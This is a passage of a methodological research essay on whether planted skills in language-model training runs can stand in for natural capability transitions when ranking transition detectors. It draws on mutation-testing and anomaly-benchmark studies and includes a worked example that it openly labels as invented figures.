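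Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the comparison with tests written by 11 language models and found that size mattered little. When the models were given correct code, the correlation between average mutation score and real-bug detection was 0.86 across models, but the correlation among test suites from the same model was weak. Mutants could therefore help distinguish good models from bad ones, but were much less useful for choosing between one model's suites.

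The closest parallel to ranking detectors is *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018). It compared eight methods for deciding which software tests to run first, scoring each by how early its ordering caught faults. Scores were about 20% higher on mutants, which are artificially planted bugs, than on real bugs. The rank correlation between the methods' scores on mutants and on real bugs was only 0.14, and the method that did best on mutants did worst on real bugs.

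Luo and colleagues then made the artificial cases harder by removing trivial and redundant mutants. This brought the average score within about 3% of the score on real bugs, but the rank correlation between the methods' scores on mutants and on real bugs was still close to zero, at −0.07. Some of the reordering may be noise, since pairwise comparisons found no significant differences between the methods on real bugs. The correlation also depended on the score used, and was 0.57 or higher when the score took running time into account.

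Artificial cases aren't always easier to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that hand-inserted bugs seemed harder to detect than real bugs.

### Benchmarks that one line of code can solve

Anomaly detection is closer to the problem of finding transitions, because it looks for unusual events in curves such as heart recordings or server traffic. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in a popular Yahoo benchmark with a single line of code, which typically flagged any unusually large jump from one point to the next.

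The settings for each series were chosen using the known answers, so the line of code isn't a usable detector. But it solved 272 of the 300 synthetic series and 44 of the 67 real ones, so the synthetic anomalies were easier to detect, though most of the real ones were easy too. A researcher can run the same check on the loss curves of a planted skill, in addition to the text-only baseline. If a simple threshold on the slope finds the transition, finding it is weak evidence of a sophisticated detector's ability.

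Wu and Keogh also compared two detectors on a heart recording with one obvious irregular beat, and both found it. When Wu and Keogh added noise, one detector still gave its highest score at the irregular beat, but the other gave its highest score somewhere else.

### Planting skills at graded difficulty

The researcher can use the same idea to measure how each detector's performance declines as the signal gets weaker. With the table of names, goods and towns, she can weaken the signal by using fewer towns and putting the wrong town in more of the sentences. With 32 towns and no errors, the loss on the answer can fall by the full 3.47 nats. With four towns and 8% of the sentences wrong, it can fall by about 1.0. With two towns, it can fall by about 0.3 if 13% of the sentences are wrong, and by 0.1 if 28% are wrong.

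These are upper limits, so she should plot the detection rate against the measured fall in loss. Noisier answers may also take longer to learn, which would make the fall more gradual as well as smaller. In separate experiments, she can vary the number of affected tokens or the overlap with other skills. The results on mutants suggest that matching natural cases on one kind of difficulty may not produce the right ranking.

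She also needs to set the alarm threshold on separate runs before she scores the detector. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) did this when it tested ways to detect a decline in a network that learns without labels. The best of seven quality metrics gave timely alarms in only 9 of 26 cases, where "timely" meant within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the start of the decline.

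A lower threshold usually gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested this trade-off on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. It averaged the warning time only over transitions the detector caught, so a detector could have a long average warning time while missing most transitions. The researcher should therefore report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the warning time together.

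Counting false alarms requires runs with nothing planted, but the model still gains natural abilities in those runs. If the detector uses only the losses on planted examples, any alarm in such a run is a false detection of the planted skill. If it analyses the whole model, an alarm might correctly indicate a natural transition. The twin-run check can help, because an alarm at the same point in both runs probably isn't due to the planted skill.

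Treating every unexplained alarm as false can make a good detector look bad. The official labels for a well-known record of New York taxi demand mark five anomalies. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and a large protest, so a detector that found only those events would have scored zero.

Finally, the researcher needs natural transitions whose timing she roughly knows, to tell which planted skills are realistic. The formation of induction heads is a good candidate. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that it happened at the same token count in all five Pythia suites it analysed. Subject–verb agreement and the shift Yang and colleagues found in OLMo-2-7B are other possibilities. For each transition, she measures how far the loss fell, on how many tokens and over how many steps, then compares the detectors'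 results with those on planted skills of similar strength.

### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher tests five detectors on 40 runs at each of four signal strengths, plus 40 runs with nothing planted. The detectors use only the losses on planted examples, so every alarm in the last column is false.

| Detector | 3.5 nats | 1.0 nat | 0.3 nats | 0.1 nats | Nothing planted |
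|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| C | 39 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| D | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| E | 39 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The detectors are practically tied at 3.5 nats, but at 0.3 nats their detection rates range from 8% to 95%. D gives a false alarm in three-quarters of the runs with nothing to find (last column), so its apparent lead over the other detectors is misleading. The researcher raises D's threshold until it gives only two false alarms in 40 new runs. D then finds 20 of 40 skills at 0.3 nats, which is worse than A and about as good as B.

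She then finds 12 natural transitions in which the loss fell by about 0.3 nats on a similar number of tokens. If planted skills are good substitutes, A should find about ten of them, B about seven, C about three and E about one. Those results would support the planted ranking, but 12 cases are too few to confirm all of it. A would lead C by 58 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 32. It would lead B by only 25 points, with a margin of about 35, so chance could explain that gap.

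If C had found ten of the 12 and A only three, the ranking of the two detectors based on planted skills would have been wrong. Planting even fainter skills of the same kind probably wouldn't help. The researcher would have to find out which feature of natural gains C detects that the planted skills lack, such as many related examples improving together.

### The shortage of natural cases

This procedure is partly circular because it needs natural transitions with known answers, and researchers plant skills because such transitions are scarce. The circularity is limited, since checking a planted scale at a few points takes fewer natural cases than building the whole scale from them. With only a dozen cases, though, many comparisons between detectors would be indeterminate in Miller and colleagues' sense.

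A commutability test also doesn't require the true answer for every sample. A laboratory can compare two methods on patients' blood without knowing the true concentration in any sample, because it needs only the relation between the two results. Similarly, a researcher can run several detectors on ordinary training runs and record how often their alarms coincide and which come first. If two detectors nearly always agree on planted skills but seldom agree on ordinary runs, the planted skills are poor substitutes or their signals are much too strong. If the patterns match, that is weaker evidence that the planted skills are good substitutes, because two detectors can share the same false alarms.

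She can also turn each known natural transition into several test cases by weakening its signal by different amounts. For induction heads, she could use fewer probe examples, add noise to the recorded losses or mix in unrelated tokens, much as Wu and Keogh added noise to the heart recording. These cases show how well a detector tolerates noise, but they can't reproduce a naturally faint transition that overlaps with several others.

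The known natural transitions are also unrepresentative, because researchers tend to discover the conspicuous ones first. A planted skill that matches induction heads may still be a poor substitute for an ability that nobody has noticed. If researchers found a transition using one kind of measurement, detectors based on similar measurements will also tend to do well on it, which adds further bias. Wu and Keogh avoided this problem for a subtle anomaly in a pulse recording by confirming it with an electrical heart recording made at the same time. A researcher could similarly determine when a transition happened using behavioural tests or by disabling attention heads, then test a detector that uses neither method.

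No published study appears to run the same detectors on both planted and natural transitions and compare how the detectors rank on each. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is probably the closest, because it predicts when transitions will happen in individual runs and counts false alarms. It notes that Hennick and Corlouer reported no false alarm rate, warning times or comparison with simpler methods. Its own indicator that needed no labelled examples failed when the study tried to confirm it.
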